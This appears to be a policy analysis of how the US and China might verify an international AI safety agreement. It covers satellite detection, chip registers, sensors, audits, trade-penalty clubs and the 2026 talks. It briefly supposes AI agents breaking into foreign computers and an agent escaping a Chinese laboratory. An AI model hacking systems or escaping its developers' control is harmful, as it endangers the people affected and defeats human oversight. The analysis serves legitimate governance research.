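Rivals can also use each other's tests when they can repeat them. If CAISI published a hijacking test and the exact version of the weights it used, Chinese researchers could run the test and check whether they got the same score. Both sides have shown some interest in this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. Its contributors include people from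 Alibaba's cloud business, Tencent, MiniMax and the British Standards Institution. The report also finds that most of the 24 countries it assessed are weak on evaluation and verification.

Repeatable tests also have limits. Developers can train on a test once it is public. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information. Repeatable tests also do not address process standards.

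Just Security suggests that a neutral technical agency might eventually do the testing, with China invited to help design it, and that all governments would defer to its findings. Such an agency would not have to favour either country's companies. But both governments would have to trust it with their most sensitive tests, and they would have to let it into their laboratories if it was to learn anything about process.

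## Could a verified international agreement do better?

Governments that would never accept each other's certificates might still agree to common rules if each could check that the others were following them. Such an agreement could govern work inside laboratories, which an import restriction does not directly affect. Every country that joined would have to open its own laboratories to checks.

### What would inspectors have to check?

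Inspectors would need to confirm that a foreign developer had declared all its large training runs, that its models had passed the required tests, that it guarded its weights properly, and that it supervised the models it used internally. Otherwise, other countries would still have to trust the developer. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty along these lines. Developers whose training runs used more than a set amount of computing power would face audits of their models, security and governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order them to pause.

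*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the checking of training runs and tests into four questions. Has the developer described its declared work accurately? Does that work follow the rules? Are known data centres also being used for undeclared work? Does the country have hidden data centres? A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering. For example, if inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the cheat will hide a data centre.

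Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. A thief can copy a finished model without using any AI chips, and running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Keeping track of chips therefore does little to show whether a company guards its weights well.

Verification also shows only that a developer followed a rule, and the rule may be wrong. Scholefield and colleagues quote UK AISI's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Inspectors could confirm that every developer had run the required tests and still miss a dangerous model.

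### How could rivals check each other?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, from billing records to chips that switch themselves off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for audits of AI companies. The table combines their ratings with those of Baker and colleagues.

| Means | What it could prove | What a rival would learn | Readiness |
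|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where the large data centres are | Their location and size | Usable now, but weak for small sites |
| Chip register and location checks | Who owns each chip and roughly where it is | The country's stock of chips | A few years of ordinary engineering |
| Site inspections | That the declared equipment is there, and whether it is running | The layout, and anything else inspectors see | Usable now, but needs many inspectors |
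| Power and network sensors | Whether chips are doing the declared kind of work | Patterns of activity | Works with honest operators; unproven against cheats |
| Checks built into chips | Which program ran and how much computing it used | Very little, if the chips are secure | Six to eight years or more |
| Tests and repeated training in a sealed facility | That a model passed its tests, or that a training run happened as described | Little more than pass or fail | Pilots for tests; repeated training needs research |
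| Company audits | How a developer guards weights and uses models internally | Its weaknesses and many of its secrets | Basic audits now; the most demanding not yet feasible |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff reveal | Usable now, with uncertain results |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is distinctive. Smaller sites are harder to spot because one with 1,000 chips has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

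Even the smallest of those would matter. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that during training. In three months, 10,000 H100s would do about 3 × 10^25 operations, more than the largest Chinese model had used by October 2026, by ChinaTalk's count. Hiding will also get easier, because better training methods let developers get the same results with fewer chips.

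Tracking chips from the factory looks more promising. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. But millions of chips are already in use. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million would still be unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

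A register could also include location checks. Servers in known places would send a chip a coded request and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that these checks would cost less than $1 million over several years. The checks could show that a chip registered in Singapore had moved to Shanghai, but not what the chip was computing.

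Sensors can provide some evidence of that. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy. Ansari warns that nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. Researchers have started on this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including during training hidden in periods when the chip was supposedly just answering users' requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole data centre and the outside world, which would avoid fitting equipment to every server. Both are early work, and a method that works on one chip may not work in a data centre with 50,000.

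The most informative checks need the developer's weights, data and code, which no company would willingly hand to a rival government. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre that both sides guard. The developer would load its model, the inspectors would load their tests, and only a short answer such as "pass" could leave the building. Inspectors could also check a training run there. The developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals during training, and inspectors would pick one interval, repeat that part of the training and see whether they got the next saved copy. UK AISI has tried confidential safety tests on secure chips with Anthropic and OpenMined, but nobody has a secure and practical system for repeating the training of a frontier model.

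Future chips might do some of this checking themselves. Nvidia's H100 can already certify which program it ran, but not across the thousands of chips that a large training run needs. Ansari cites an estimate that developing suitable chips would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely would take another four years.

China would also have reason to distrust a monitoring device designed in California. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each bloc could make its own guard processor, and that each AI chip would carry both and lock if they disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspecting one in every 1,000 produced would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

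Checking a rival's security is harder still, because an inspector who finds a flaw that exposes the model's weights could use it to steal them. METR's review of OpenAI is a poor precedent for rivals, because METR is American and worked under OpenAI's conditions. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Rivals would want that level, but it isn't feasible yet. Hardware could eventually help. Baker and colleagues mention encrypting weights so that only approved chips could read them, which inspectors could confirm without searching the developer's network for security flaws.

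Staff may know about violations that no sensor would detect. But a Chinese engineer who reported one to foreign inspectors would take a considerable risk, and Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are.

An agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely mainly on satellites, inspections, interviews and an incomplete chip register. These would probably expose a huge undeclared data centre, but would be unlikely to show what a laboratory's AI agents did on a given day.

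### Trade restrictions as the penalty

Governments also need a way to respond when they catch a violation. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose using trade. An international organisation would set minimum standards for AI and certify countries, not companies, based on whether their governments enforced those standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to apply both rules to stay certified.

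Aviation already has something like a verified international agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for how governments supervise airlines. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country doesn't meet them, that country's airlines can't start new routes to the United States.

The developer's own government would carry out most inspections, as under mutual recognition, but a single organisation would judge every government, and those that failed would face a penalty. The organisation would still need independent evidence, since a government might be lenient with its own companies. The United States might not qualify, because it has no binding safety standards for frontier models.

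### The Montreal Protocol and climate clubs

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which aimed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the rules anyway.

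Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. It is hard to say how much its trade restrictions contributed, because industry also developed substitutes, and poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help with the cost. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to create the fund.

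The members also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible. Trager's import rule would face the same difficulty, because a car carries no trace of the AI model used to help design it.

Cheating on CFCs is also easier to detect than secret AI training, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air, while training a model leaves no such chemical to measure. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and a year later they used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

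William Nordhaus applied a similar idea to carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each country would like the others to pay for cutting emissions, so voluntary agreements tend to achieve little. In Nordhaus's proposal, club members charge at least an agreed price for carbon and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, no large club survived without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for nearly every region to join, but with a price of $100, even a 10 per cent tariff was far from enough.

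Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that such a club could achieve 33 to 68 per cent of the possible carbon reduction, depending on who starts it. A club that begins with more large economies can demand a higher carbon price before outsiders prefer to stay out. An AI club would probably face the same trade-off. It could fairly easily enforce a duty to report accidents, but a long halt to training would need a far heavier penalty because it would be much more expensive to accept.

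### How a club grows, or doesn't

An invented example shows why the club's size matters so much. Suppose a group of countries agrees to buy AI products only from members. Let L be what an outsider would lose each year if every foreign market closed to it, m the club's share of the world market, and C the annual cost of complying with the club's rules. The outsider joins if:

m × L > C

The founders have 25 per cent of the market, and five other countries decide in turn. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

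| Country | Its market share | L | C | Club's share when it decides | Loss if it stays out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 500 | 100 | 25% | 125 | Joins |
| Q | 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 35% | 350 | Joins |
| R | 10% | 500 | 200 | 45% | 225 | Joins |
| S | 15% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 55% | 1,100 | Joins |
| T | 30% | 4,000 | 3,200 | 70% | 2,800 | Stays out |

Only P would have joined the original club. Each new member then raises the penalty for staying out enough that the next one joins, until the club reaches T. If the founders had only 15 per cent of the market, P would lose $75 million by staying out but pay $100 million to join, so the club would never grow.

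The club could persuade T to join by paying a little more than $400 million of T's costs, as the ozone fund did for poorer countries. It could also extend the penalty to other goods. If a complete boycott cost T another $1 billion, staying out would cost it $3.5 billion and it would join. It would be better still for T to be a founder, because the club would then start with 55 per cent of the market and the other four would all have reason to join immediately.

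The example leaves out what the members lose by giving up T's products. A large loss would make their threat less credible.

### China's position, free weights and rival clubs

China resembles country T. Its AI developers earn so little that losing their foreign customers would be a small penalty for an economy of China's size. Free weights reduce the penalty further, because a developer loses no sale when a country refuses a free model. If this halved T's possible loss, staying out of the agreement would cost T only $1.4 billion.

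Nordhaus would address a weak penalty by taxing all of an outsider's exports, whether or not they involve much carbon. Doing this for AI would punish unrelated exporters, such as furniture makers, for the conduct of software companies, and it would probably breach WTO rules. Restricting chips, the other half of Trager's proposal, would be better targeted because chips can't be downloaded, very few companies can make advanced ones, and Chinese developers badly want them.

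But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and the restrictions give China no reason to comply if they stay in place either way. Washington would have to offer to relax them in return for verified safeguards. Baker and colleagues think that better verification could make this possible, because exporters could confirm how buyers were using their chips instead of cutting off whole countries. The drawback for Washington is that chip controls probably slow Chinese developers more than anything else it does.

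China could also start its own club. Suppose T announces that it will close its 30 per cent of the market to anyone who joins the founders' club. Joining would then cost S $1.6 billion ($1 billion in compliance and $600 million in lost trade with T), while staying out would cost it $1.1 billion. The same threat would keep P, Q and R out, leaving only the founders in their club. Many real countries use both American and Chinese models and would be very reluctant to choose between them.

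This is a strong reason to begin with an agreement between the United States and China instead of building a club against one of them. Verification would still be possible between two rival blocs. Aarne and Petrie's paired guard processors would work best with just two blocs, and other countries could trust the result unless they suspected the two of colluding. Enforcement would be weaker, because neither country can punish the other without serious harm to itself while the United States controls chip technology and China controls rare earths.

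Threats can also spoil the negotiations they are supposed to help. When a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 for talks on AI risk, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

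Supporters of trade penalties could cite the Montreal Protocol, which used them without driving countries away. But its restrictions followed from rules that members had already accepted for themselves, and the protocol also offered money and extra time. An American demand that China accept inspectors, with no offer to admit Chinese ones, would look very different. The two governments reached a narrow agreement in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, while the chip controls were in force. Pressure therefore doesn't rule out cooperation where both sides see the same danger.

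### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals and revived the talks. The Trump administration, which had shown little interest in the subject, began to explore an emergency channel.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another round by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). The Chinese government's English version, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but still says "AI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Neither version limits what developers may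 train or mentions inspections, shared tests or any other means of verification. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

Trump's remarks afterwards were discouraging for anyone who hoped for more. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about the American lead, which he put at a year or more, but inspections would also require some openness.

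The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a vaguer statement by Xi that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA later noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Washington was not offering to trade chips for safeguards.

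Public accounts of the November meeting give no sign that the leaders discussed verification either. A promise about military decisions would be especially hard to verify because it concerns how officers use software on secret systems rather than how many chips a company runs.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, although it still needs much work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

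Each government could check some of the other's reports without inspectors. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, the hospital would have records of the attack, and American officials could compare them with China's report. But they would have no records of an agent that escaped in a Chinese laboratory and never reached a foreign computer.
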